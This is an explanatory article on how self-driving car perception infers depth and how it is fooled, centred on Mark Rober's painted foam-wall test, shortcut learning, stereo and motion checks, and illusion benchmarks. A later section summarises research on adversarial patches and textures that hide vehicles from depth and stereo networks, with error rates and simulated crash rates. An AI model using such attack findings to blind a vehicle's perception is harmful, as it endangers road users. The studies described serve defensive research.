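# When machine perception trusts surface cues over physical plausibility

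## How a machine infers the world from its sensors

Machine perception means estimating a machine's surroundings from its sensor readings. In a 2025 test, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober sent a Tesla towards a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. The car went through the foam without slowing down, according to *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*.

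A car can hit such a wall even when its camera records the wall perfectly well. The camera records a pattern of light, and software must infer from it where the solid objects are so that the car can avoid them. Researchers call a trick like Rober's a physical attack, which means a change that someone makes to objects or light in the real world so that a perception system misreads them. The term covers changes made by testers as well as vandals.

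Rober set out to test Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. In a driverless car, no human has the job of watching the road, so nobody is there to catch the same misreading.

### From sensor to brakes

The classical design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its stages, and the painted wall is a useful example to trace through them.

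Cameras record colour and brightness, lidar times the reflections of laser pulses, and radar picks up reflected radio waves. Satellite positioning and wheel sensors help locate the car on a map. Perception software then detects objects, sorts them into classes such as car or pedestrian, and marks the ground the car could drive on.

The machine also needs distances. Lidar and radar measure these, but a camera-based system has to estimate them. Miller describes two of the usual methods in *Seeing Like a Sedan*: comparing views from slightly different angles, and comparing frames from different moments. The second method takes time because the system has to wait for more frames. The camera-guided Mercedes cars that Ernst Dickmanns built in the 1990s needed several frames to locate a vehicle that had just cut in ahead. They drove at up to 130 kilometres an hour, and at that speed a car travels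 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second.

Tracking links detections from one moment to the next to work out each object's speed and direction. Prediction extends those movements a few seconds ahead, planning picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. If the perception stage has marked asphalt painted on a wall as drivable ground, tracking has no object to follow and the planner has no reason to brake, so the car hits the wall even if every later stage works as designed.

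Tesla has merged these steps. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, described a single neural network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next driving action, with no explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road edges. Engineers call such a network end-to-end. They train all of it at once on the final action, so errors in that action are used to correct every part of the network, including the parts that process the video. One of Elluswamy's reasons for this design is that information, including information about uncertainty, is lost when perception passes its results to planning. This is a fair complaint, because a perception program that reports "road" when it should report "probably road" discards uncertainty that might have made the planner slow down.

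The merger is rarely complete, though. Elluswamy added that engineers can prompt the same network for a 3D map of occupied space or a list of traffic signs, which helps with debugging, although only the control actions matter in the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its components together, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes explicit representations of objects and road layouts between them, plus a separate layer that verifies each planned path. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that "end-to-end" refers to the training objective and that a system described this way can still have internal structure. The label alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a car's software could compare "road ahead" with a second measurement at any point.

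### Cues, and the shortcuts that training finds

A machine has to infer the scene in front of its camera because infinitely many scenes could have produced the same image. A point at sideways offset X and distance Z appears in the image at position x = fX/Z, where f is a constant of the camera. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a gap two metres wide at 20 metres fills the same pixels as a gap four metres wide at 40 metres. A mural can produce the same image as a real road, because the painter can put matching paint wherever the line of sight to a point on the road crosses the wall.

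Better software cannot remove this ambiguity from a single image. It has to rely on cues, which are features of the input that usually accompany some fact about the world. Converging lines, for example, usually accompany a road that runs into the distance. A neural network learns its cues in training, which reinforces any cue that works on the training data, whether or not the engineers intended it.

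In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have worked just as well on the training pictures, and nothing in the data indicated which rule was the right one.

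They define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their best-known example from photographs is a network that recognises a cow on grass but misses one on a beach. They also warn that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, since the extra data contain the same systematic biases.

Like the grass, cues in driving logs can mislead a network. Many driving networks first learn by copying recorded human drivers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic case in which the recordings include the dashboard, so the learner may pick up the rule "brake when the brake indicator is lit". The rule fits the recordings very well, but the real cause of both the braking and the light was a hazard on the road.

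*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such rules in a finished system. The method deletes one object at a time from a planner's internal list and measures how far the planned path moves, which gives an influence I between 0 and 1. It also computes a plausibility ρ, on the same scale, that the object could physically matter, based on the object's overlap with the car's path, its time to collision and its class. The core of the score is I × (1 − ρ), which is high only when the plan depends on something that could not affect the car.

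The audit tested SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, on real road scenes. On average, objects that could matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much as objects that could not. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard accuracy scores by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem. The audit takes its geometry from the planner's own perception output, so it cannot check a painted wall that perception missed.

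Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase of training, after imitation, in which reinforcement learning rewards the network for safe outcomes, partly in simulated emergencies. A shortcut that causes simulated crashes then loses reward, but only if the simulator includes the right emergency. Elluswamy, who named spurious correlations as a problem, described software that searches the fleet's driving for rare situations to train on. Both methods should help with events that happen occasionally, but walls painted as roads almost never occur. Nearly everything that looks like a road in a driving log is a road, so a network that equates "looks like road" with "drivable" is almost never penalized for it in training. In November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still listed shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving, and described it as unclear whether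 adding models that handle language brings causal reasoning or new shortcuts.

### Adding up the evidence

Since no cue is certain, a system needs some way to weigh several of them. Probability theory supplies a rule. Take two hypotheses, "wall" and "open road". The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second, and in logarithms the evidence simply adds:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + the sum, over all cues, of log (P(cue | wall) / P(cue | road))

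Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the cue appears with a wall than with an open road. The rule holds if the cues are independent, meaning that once you know which hypothesis is true, seeing one cue doesn't help you predict the other.

This example applies the rule with invented numbers and base-10 logarithms. Before the sensors take a reading, the odds of a wall are 1 to 1,000, or −3. The camera then detects asphalt texture and converging lane lines, both of which an open road almost always shows. Suppose that one wall in ten has a road painted on it, an unrealistically high share that keeps the arithmetic simple. Each cue then has a likelihood ratio of one tenth, or −1. Finally, lidar detects a flat surface 40 metres ahead, a reading 10,000 times as likely with a wall as without one, or +4.

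| | Camera cues added separately | Camera cues counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | −3 | −3 |
| Asphalt texture | −1 | −1 |
| Converging lines | −1 | 0 |
| Lidar surface at 40 m | +4 | +4 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of a wall | 9% | 50% |

The right-hand column is correct. The walls that show painted asphalt are the same walls that show painted lane lines, so adding both cues counts the same evidence twice. A careful planner would also brake at 9%, because a needless stop does far less harm than a crash. Without the lidar reading, though, even the correct total is −4, or one chance in 10,000. A car that braked at that level could never drive, because the chance of a wall was ten times higher before it checked its sensors.

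Robots use this sum routinely. Mapping software divides space into cells and keeps a log-odds value for each. In the version described in *OHM* (Stepanas, Williams and colleagues, 2022), a laser return from inside a cell raises its value and a beam that passes through lowers it. This method is the default in three widely used mapping packages, according to Berlenko and Krinkin's *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026). Programmers usually cap the total, commonly at 10 in natural logarithms, which is a probability of about 99.9955%. Without a cap, a cell that had looked empty for a long time would need an equally long run of contrary readings before the map changed.

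The same addition works for cameras. *Predicting Semantic Map Representations from Images using Pyramid Occupancy Networks* (2020) uses it to combine estimates from a ring of cameras and over 20 seconds of driving, subtracting the starting log-odds from each new estimate so that they are not counted repeatedly. But if the system treats successive frames of the same mural as independent evidence, its estimated probability of a road that is not there keeps rising. A large end-to-end network does not carry out this sum explicitly, and only tests can show whether it has learned a good substitute.

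The table also shows when redundancy is useful. Redundancy is a second way of establishing the same fact, and it helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. A painter can fake both asphalt texture and lane lines, so lane lines are a poor backup for texture, while lidar is a good backup for both. People often use the word too loosely, for any car with many sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) distinguishes redundancy from the sensors' complementary strengths, with lidar supplying 3D shape and cameras supplying the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights. A lidar reading does not back up a camera on whether the light is red. Sensor fusion combines the different kinds of reading into one estimate of the scene, and a fused system can have plenty of redundancy for one fact and none for another.

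### Improbable scenes and impossible ones

People who watch the wall test tend to say that the car accepted something implausible, but "implausible" has two meanings here, which lead to opposite conclusions.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, distinguishes improbable events from impossible ones with the example of chilling a drink. Chilling it with snow is improbable because people seldom do it, but it would work, whereas chilling it with fire is impossible. A wall across an open road is also improbable but physically possible, and a system that relies heavily on what is common will tend to mistake it for road.

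A car's motion can reveal whether the road ahead is real or painted on a mural. For a car travelling at speed v, anything at distance Z grows in the image at a relative rate of v/Z. At 20 metres a second, a patch of real road 10 metres ahead grows at a rate of 2 per second, and a patch 100 metres ahead at only 0.2. If the road is painted on a mural 40 metres ahead, the "near" and "distant" asphalt both grow at 0.5 per second, which is impossible for a flat, stationary road. An interpretation is physically consistent if it agrees with geometry, motion and the persistence of objects. Interpreting the mural as a road fails on motion.

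In the log-odds sum, rarity is part of the starting odds and inconsistency is part of the likelihood ratios. Uniform growth is almost impossible on an open road and exactly what a wall produces, so a clean measurement of it would add a very large positive number, far outweighing the −3 for the rarity of walls. A clean measurement is hard to get because the difference in growth is small. At 30 frames a second, a patch 60 pixels wide grows by one pixel per frame if it is paint at 40 metres and by 0.4 of a pixel if it is road at 100 metres. The difference builds up over several frames, and the car travels two-thirds of a metre in each. Although this evidence comes from the same camera as the misleading texture, it still provides redundancy against paint, because paint cannot reproduce the growth of a real road. It would not help against glare, which spoils both the texture and the growth measurement.

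To use such evidence, a system needs an expectation of how an open road would change as the car advances. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how a scene would look, move or respond, and the system can check new input against these predictions. Lepori and colleagues add that a world model must represent the principles behind change as well as where things are.

Carmakers use the term "world model" slightly differently. Waymo (2026) calls a generative simulator the Waymo World Model, and Elluswamy showed a Tesla network that generates the video all eight cameras would record after a given steering or braking command. These networks predict how scenes change, and training against them may well teach a driving network to respond to implausible motion. But a good simulator in the data centre does not show whether the car compares predictions with what its cameras record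 on the road.

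## Judging distance from an image, and why a picture of a road can pass for a road

Monocular depth estimation means predicting the distance of every point in a scene from one image. A single image does not contain enough information to determine those distances, but neural networks estimate them well on ordinary scenes. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small version of a network called Depth Anything V2 gets 97.3% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true depth on a standard set of indoor photographs, once its output has the right overall scale. Such estimates work because a few extra assumptions usually hold, for instance that roads are flat and cars are of typical height. A wall painted to look like a road breaks those assumptions but can produce the same image as a real road.

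### Two formulas for distance

Suppose that the road is flat and that a camera at height H looks straight ahead. A point on the road at distance Z lies H below the camera, so it appears fH/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera constant from the previous section. Solving for Z gives the first cue, height in the image:

Z = f·H / (y − y_horizon)

Here y counts pixels downwards. The second cue is apparent size. An object of true height S at distance Z appears s = fS/Z pixels tall, so

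Z = f·S / s

Suppose f = 1,000 pixels, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a wall 40 metres ahead has a road painted on it. In the image, the wall meets the real road 37.5 pixels below the horizon, and everything between that line and the horizon is paint. For a painted road point 10 pixels below the horizon, the first formula gives 1,000 × 1.5 / 10 = 150 metres. That point is actually 40 metres away and 1.1 metres up the wall.

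If the painter adds a car standing at that point, the second formula gives the same wrong distance. A car 1.5 metres tall would appear 10 pixels tall at 150 metres, so the painter makes it 40 centimetres tall on the wall, and the formula again gives 1,000 × 1.5 / 10 = 150 metres. The two cues agree because the same painter supplied both, and both are wrong by 110 metres.

The height formula needs the position of the horizon, and at long range a small error in that position matters a lot. An error of two pixels, about a tenth of a degree of camera tilt, turns 150 metres into 125 or 188. The size formula needs the object's true size, which a camera cannot measure. The benchmark *DepthCues* (2024) tests large vision models on six depth cues that people use, all of which are present in a competent mural: height in the image, size, perspective, occlusion, texture gradient, and light and shadow.

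### Which cues trained networks use

Nobody programs these formulas into a modern depth network, so researchers have to test whether it behaves as if it used them. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, a widely used collection of recordings from a car. They cut cars out of some street photographs and pasted them into others, as if the cars stood at one to three times their original distance. When they changed both position and size to match the new distance, the network's distance estimates changed to match. When they changed only the position, the estimates still increased with distance, but they were slightly too long and varied more. When they changed only the size, the estimates did not change.

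A network that relies on position must account for where the horizon is, and MonoDepth did so only partly. When the true horizon shifted in the image, the horizon implied by the depth map shifted by 0.60 times as much in one test and 0.71 times as much in another. This matters on the road because a car's nose dips when it brakes, which shifts the horizon in the image. If the horizon moved by 10 pixels and the network corrected for 6, the remaining 4-pixel error would change the example's estimate of 150 metres to 107 or 250, depending on the direction of the shift.

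The same experiments show what the network needed to detect an obstacle. A refrigerator and a dog pasted onto the road appeared in the depth map as flat road. When the researchers painted a dark shadow under them, the network detected both, although it cut the refrigerator off at the line between its two doors. It also detected an almost complete car when only the car's bottom and side edges remained. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and the network had apparently learned that an obstacle starts at a strong edge on the ground. A good mural hides this edge because the painted asphalt continues the real asphalt where the two meet.

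That result came from one network trained on one dataset. Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, ran similar copy-and-paste tests on two networks that draw 3D boxes around cars, and found that the estimated distance responded most strongly to apparent size. Distance was also the detectors' main source of error. One scored 55.6 out of 100 when it estimated only each car's distance and the researchers supplied everything else, but 99.1 when it estimated only the car's dimensions. Networks therefore differ in the cue they rely on most, but the difference hardly matters for a painted wall because a painter can reproduce either cue.

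Newer and much larger models still follow these cues. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven of them which of two objects was closer. In computer-generated scenes where the nearer object sat higher in the image than the farther one, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only 42.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. It scored 94.4% when the cues agreed with the true depth. It makes sense that models learn to rely on vertical position, because in real photographs where one object sat clearly lower than the other, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases.

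Zou and Marttinen also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's internal representations of the two objects. In the misleading scenes, it recovered the correct depth order 99.0% of the time, even though Qwen's own answers were mostly wrong. A wrong answer about distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has no representation of distance. When the researchers strengthened the internal depth signal, accuracy in the same kind of scene rose to 71.4%. On real photographs the gain was smaller, and two models from the Gemma family got worse.

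### Flat pictures that gain depth

Two datasets from 2025 tested depth networks on the kind of pictures a mural painter might produce. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of real illusions, including chalk drawings of pits, forced-perspective murals and large advertisements. About 80% are outdoors, and 40% lie on pedestrian walkways. Annotators outlined every illusion by hand and excluded any real people or objects standing on it. The researchers then took four random crops of each photograph, centred on the illusion, to produce 1,872 pairs of full and cropped views.

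The crops test how much a network depends on the surroundings. In one example from the paper, Depth Anything V2 correctly treats a patterned stretch of road as flat when shown the whole street, but predicts large obstacles when shown only the patterned part. A car's camera can easily get a similarly limited view, for instance when a truck blocks the rest of the street.

The benchmark has no measured depths, so it scores the shape of the prediction. It computes second differences of the predicted depth inside the outlined region, which are zero on an even slope and large wherever the prediction bends. The sum of the largest tenth of them is t, and each pair of views has two such sums, t = (t_full, t_crop). The Deviation Composite Score measures false relief:

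DCS = |average of t| + average of |t|

The bars stand for the length of the vector. The Confusion Composite Score measures how far the two views disagree. It uses an average response μ for each view, with c = (μ_full − μ_crop)/√2:

CCS = |average of c| + average of |c|

Lower is better for both. Six families of networks all produced relief that was not there:

| Network | False relief (DCS) | Disagreement between views (CCS × 1,000) |
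|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.5 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 1.6 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 0.9 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 1.5 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.7 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.1 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, after retraining | 59 | 0.2 |

Ali and colleagues give a good reason to be careful about naming the cause of such failures. They built a system that attached a likely cause, such as a reflection or a thin object, to each region where a depth network failed. The labels sounded reasonable, but when five people judged 300 of the regions without seeing the labels, their consensus matched the system's labels only at chance level. The researchers also edited images to remove the supposed cause, and only one of the four edits supported its label.

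Nguyen and colleagues made an edit of this kind, comparing an illusion with an altered image of the same scene without the illusion. The DCS was about 861 with the illusion and 54 without it, which is decent evidence that the painted content produces the false relief. The edit does not test their broader explanation, that the networks rely on patterns from large-scale training over local geometry, though that explanation may well be right.

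The DCS can also fail to penalize a model that is fooled by the painted wall. Inverting the first formula gives the inverse depth of a flat road, 1/Z = (y − y_horizon)/(fH), which increases linearly down the image, so its second differences are zero. Depth Anything V2 outputs inverse depth, so it could mistake a wall for an open road and still score almost perfectly, apart from a kink at the horizon. The benchmark is much better at detecting false pits and bumps than at detecting that a model has missed a real wall.

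The last row of the table comes from a retraining method that changes few of the network's parameters. It penalizes bends inside the outlined illusions and keeps the network's output close to the original everywhere else. Without the second constraint, the flattening spread to the background and distorted real objects. The penalty and the DCS measure nearly the same thing, so a large drop in the DCS was to be expected. The test on someone else's data, described below, is more interesting. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested the retrained network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where its tendency to flatten things could do harm.

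### Checks that need only cameras

Cameras can do more than look at one picture. A second camera, or a second moment, gives a measurement that paint cannot easily fake.

Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side, a distance B apart. A point at distance Z appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is

d = f·B / Z

With cameras half a metre apart, every point on the wall at 40 metres has a disparity of 12.5 pixels. A real road point at 150 metres would have a disparity of 3.3 pixels. Half a pixel of matching error shifts the wall's estimated distance by less than two metres, so the two cases are easy to tell apart without waiting for another frame.

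Motion parallax is the same measurement made with one moving camera. Nearby points shift more in the image than distant ones, so if the car drifts 20 centimetres sideways in its lane, the painted point shifts by 5 pixels and the real one by 1.3.

Driving straight ahead gives a third check, the rate of expansion. The relative growth rate v/Z from the previous section, turned upside down, gives

s / (ds/dt) = Z / v

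The system can measure the time until contact from the images without knowing the car's speed or the feature's true size. At 20 metres a second, that time is 2 seconds for every mark on the wall 40 metres away, but 7.5 seconds for real road 150 metres away.

| Measurement | Painted point on the wall at 40 m | Real road point at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels below the horizon | 10 | 10 |
| Stereo disparity, cameras 0.5 m apart | 12.5 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
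| Shift after a 0.2 m sideways drift | 5 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| Pixels below the horizon after driving 10 m | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Time to contact at 20 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 s |

The fourth row shows a check that requires only the single-image formula and a wheel sensor. After the car has driven 10 metres, the painted point is 13.3 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives a distance of 112.5 metres, which is 37.5 metres less than before. A point on a stationary road would be only 10 metres closer, so interpreting the painting as a road is physically inconsistent, even though each frame looks plausible by itself.

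A car has only a short time to use these checks. At 20 metres a second, braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 40 metres away, the car must detect it within the first 15 metres, which take three quarters of a second. Driving the 10 metres in the table takes half a second, and the two cases then differ by 2.6 pixels. A good tracker can measure that difference if the painting has enough visible detail to track.

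A continuous lane line doesn't help a camera tell a road painted on a wall from a real one if the painter puts the vanishing point straight ahead of the camera and at its height. As the car approaches, the mural expands around that point, but a line that runs into the point stays where it was, so the painted lane line keeps lining up with the real one until the crash. Only features with an end, such as dashes, cracks and patches, reveal the expansion. Stereo vision has a similar difficulty because the left and right images of a smooth, evenly coloured surface contain nothing distinctive to match.

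The checks also fail in different situations. Suppose a truck with a road painted on its rear doors is driving ahead at the same speed as the car. The gap is constant, so the picture does not expand and its time to contact is infinite, as it would be for something extremely far away. Stereo would still measure the truck's distance correctly.

### Pictures, screens, glass and mirrors

To test how well networks use a second view, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of nearly 3,000 scenes, described in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*. It covers paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos replayed on screens, holograms and mirrors. Most of the training images come from web videos and video generators, and their depths are computed. The real test images, 617 frames from 72 scenes, have depths measured with a lidar-based camera, but they include only the paintings,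 pictures and screens. For glass and other shiny or transparent objects, the researchers used the existing Booster dataset.

The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than 2 pixels. For the illusions, it also gives the average error in distance as a percentage of the true distance. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Input | Illusions: pixels wrong | Illusions: distance error | Transparent surfaces: pixels wrong | Other surfaces in Booster: pixels wrong |
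|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5% | 14% | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| Marigold | One image | 65.7% | 45% | 76.3% | 56.8% |
| Depth Pro | One image | 87.1% | 28% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Metric3D | One image | 94.1% | 34% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Dust3R | Several views | 52.9% | 25% | 73.4% | 47.2% |
| VGGT | Several views | 53.3% | 13% | 72.2% | 32.3% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24.3% | 4% | 67.8% | 13.1% |
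| MochaStereo | Stereo pair | 25.5% | 4% | 66.6% | 12.3% |
| StereoAnything | Stereo pair | 29.0% | 11% | 73.5% | 20.1% |
| Combined method of Yao and colleagues | Stereo pair | 26.7% | 3% | 56.8% | 10.1% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that single-image depth fails on pictures and screens, while stereo matching fails on glass and mirrors. Stereo matching works on a print because the ink is in the same place for both cameras, so it matches the ink and measures the distance to the paper. With glass, it matches whatever is visible through the pane or reflected in it, and measures the distance to that instead.

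A mirror is a worse problem than a mural, whose disparity, parallax and expansion match the distance to the painted surface. A post 10 metres in front of a flat mirror appears 10 metres behind it, and all three cues are correct for an object at that place. The mirror therefore defeats all the camera checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The results are less clear-cut than the conclusion. Single-image networks also do badly on glass, and most do worse there than stereo. But stereo loses most of its advantage on transparent surfaces, where RAFT-Stereo's share of wrong pixels rises from 13.1% to 67.8%. Some of the single-image networks' error also comes from getting the scale wrong. When the researchers corrected the scale of Depth Pro's output using the true depths, its share of wrong pixels on the illusions fell from 87.1% to 45.0%. Nguyen and colleagues also point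 out that most of the scenes are small, on tables and indoor walls. Depth Anything V2 was typically off by about 15 centimetres, so its 61.5% score does not mean that it missed 61.5% of the walls.

The rows for Dust3R and VGGT matter most for cars. Both networks take several views, so their input contained evidence against the illusion, but they still got more than half the pixels wrong. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. A second camera adds redundancy only if the network gives its view enough weight.

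The method in the last row tries to set the weights deliberately. It computes a stereo estimate and a single-image estimate, and a vision-language model helps to judge where the stereo estimate is reliable, for instance by identifying glass. On transparent surfaces, the share of pixels with errors was 56.8%, compared with 80.4% for a stereo-only version of the same system.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their retrained network on the same real illusions without training it on them. With a single image, and with the overall scale corrected from the true depths, it got 26.7% of pixels wrong, surprisingly about the same as the stereo methods. The photographs must have contained usable signs of flatness, perhaps a frame or the surrounding wall, which ordinary training had not taught the network to use. The network would presumably still fail on a mural without such signs, since a single image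 of it really is ambiguous.

### Patterns optimized against depth networks

A mural fools a depth network for much the same reasons it fools people. Researchers can also use a computer to adjust a printed pattern until the network's distance estimate is badly wrong. The pattern need not look like a road or anything else recognizable. Most studies of such patterns attempt what security researchers call a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected.

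*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, by Cheng, Liang and colleagues, is an early example with a real vehicle. A patch covering a ninth of a vehicle's rear shifted the estimated depth by more than 6 metres on average. In drives on three routes, a detector using the estimated depth found the vehicle in 5.16% of video frames, down from 90.70%.

In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered whole cars with an adversarial pattern so that it would work from any side. In simulation, the pattern caused an average depth error of 12.75 metres in a network called Monodepth2, compared with about 3 metres for a random pattern. The error was 6.78 metres for Manydepth, which can compare several frames, and 2.24 metres for Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad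 weather. These differences are large enough that a result for one network is weak evidence about another. On a printed model car at 1:24 scale, Monodepth2's error was still above 10 metres, both indoors and outdoors.

A pattern on the road near a car can also change the car's estimated distance. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that depth networks trained for driving rely heavily on the road surface to estimate an obstacle's distance, which fits with MonoDepth's dependence on where an object touches the ground. Altered road markings shifted the estimated distances of nearby objects, with an average relative shift of about 1.5 across eight networks.

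Patterns can also fool stereo systems, which were supposed to be safer because they depend on geometry. The formula d = fB/Z is sound, but a network using it must find the same point in both images, and a pattern can be designed so that a wrong match looks as good as the right one. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) digitally inserted such patterns into street images. The network RAFT-Stereo placed one patch 14.1 metres away when its true distance was 7. The final version of the attack made depth estimates badly wrong across 55% to 97% of the patch on the stereo networks PSMNet, DeepPruner and STTR, compared with 2% to 8% for patches from earlier attacks. Printed patches had a weaker effect, which the researchers attribute partly to taking the left and right pictures separately with one phone. The patches also disrupted the output of an Intel RealSense, a commercial stereo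 depth camera.

An attacker would not usually know which network a car runs, so it matters whether a pattern made for one network works on others. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine stereo networks, which make 72 pairs of a source and a target. Patches from the usual optimization methods mostly did not transfer. In 85% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the method, the target network got less than a tenth of the patch wrong. Their own method searches through simple visual patterns and needs only the network's outputs. With its patches, the target got at least a tenth of the patch wrong in every pair, and more than half wrong in 60% of them. On a small robotic vehicle with industrial stereo cameras, the error rate stayed above 40% even in poor light.

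*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to demonstrating a crash. Earlier hiding attacks pushed a car's estimated distance towards infinity, which leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. This study instead covered the whole car in a texture that gives it the same estimated depth as its surroundings. The texture cut the share of the car's pixels that stood out clearly from the background from 57–79% with ordinary paint to 6–8%, depending on which of five stereo networks was used. The researchers then connected the networks to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The simulated vehicle hit the textured car in 62% to 76% of runs and never hit the ordinary one. On a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale, photographed with two phones, the texture again left less than 10% of the pixels standing out.

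These results are good evidence that stereo networks can miss a solid object, but weaker evidence about cars on the road. The collisions happened in simulation, and the physical tests used a scale model, printed boards and a small robot. The attacks also target only the matching of two images taken at the same moment. A textured car still expands in the image at a rate consistent with its true distance, so a check over time could catch what the stereo network missed. But that check would have to track the same texture from frame to frame, and a pattern that confuses matching between two cameras may also confuse matching between frames.

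## The painted-wall tests on cars

The best-known painted-wall tests on full-size cars come from YouTube. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with about 65 million subscribers, published his in March 2025 as part of *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, a video that compares two vehicles. One was Rober's own Tesla Model Y, running Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed. The other was a prototype based on the Lexus RX, with a Luminar lidar. Rober sent both cars towards a child-sized mannequin in five situations, and then towards a foam wall printed with a photograph of the road.

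Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* and Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test* report the same results:

| Trial | Tesla (cameras) | Lexus (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin standing in the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| Mannequin running out from behind a car | Stopped | Stopped |
| Mannequin in thick fog | Hit it | Stopped |
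| Mannequin in heavy artificial rain | Hit it | Stopped |
| Mannequin in front of dazzling lights | Stopped just in time | Stopped |
| Foam wall with a photograph of the road | Drove through it | Stopped |

According to Jalopnik, the rain at first hid the mannequin from the lidar, so the Lexus detected it later, but still in time. The Tesla hit the wall at about 40 miles an hour. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*.

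### How early a car must recognize the wall

At 40 miles an hour, a car covers 17.9 metres a second. If the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

The car reaches that point 1.3 seconds before it would hit the wall. A delay of half a second between recognizing the wall and braking fully adds another 9 metres, so in practice the car should recognize it from about 32 metres away. Braking later than that still reduces the speed of the crash, but not by much:

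| Distance from the wall when full braking starts | Result from 40 mph |
|---|---|
| 32 m | Stops 9 m short |
| 23 m | Stops at the wall |
| 15 m | Hits it at 23 mph |
| 10 m | Hits it at 30 mph |
| 0.3 m (one foot) | Hits it at 40 mph |

### The dispute over Rober's video

The first accusation was that Autopilot had been off. TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road* cites frames in which the car's display lacks the "rainbow road" graphic that appears when Autopilot is on. Rober responded by releasing uncut footage of the crash. Electrek reviewed it and found that Rober fumbled the double tap that turns Autopilot on, then succeeded when he tried again. Neither Autopilot nor the car's automatic emergency braking then reacted to the wall.

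The same footage started a second argument, over why Autopilot disengaged just before the car hit the wall. The YouTuber Kevin Paffrath accused Rober of switching it off. Rober replied that it had disengaged 17 frames before impact and that "my feet weren't touching the brake or gas", as Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, enough time for the car to travel 10 metres. By then it was too close to stop, so the disengagement, whether or not Rober caused it, cannot explain the crash.

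Autopilot has also disengaged just before earlier crashes. Hawkins, in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, cites a 2022 investigation by the US road-safety regulator into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. In 16 of those crashes, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. The regulator found no evidence that Tesla intended to avoid blame, and Tesla counts any crash within five seconds after Autopilot disengages as an Autopilot crash.

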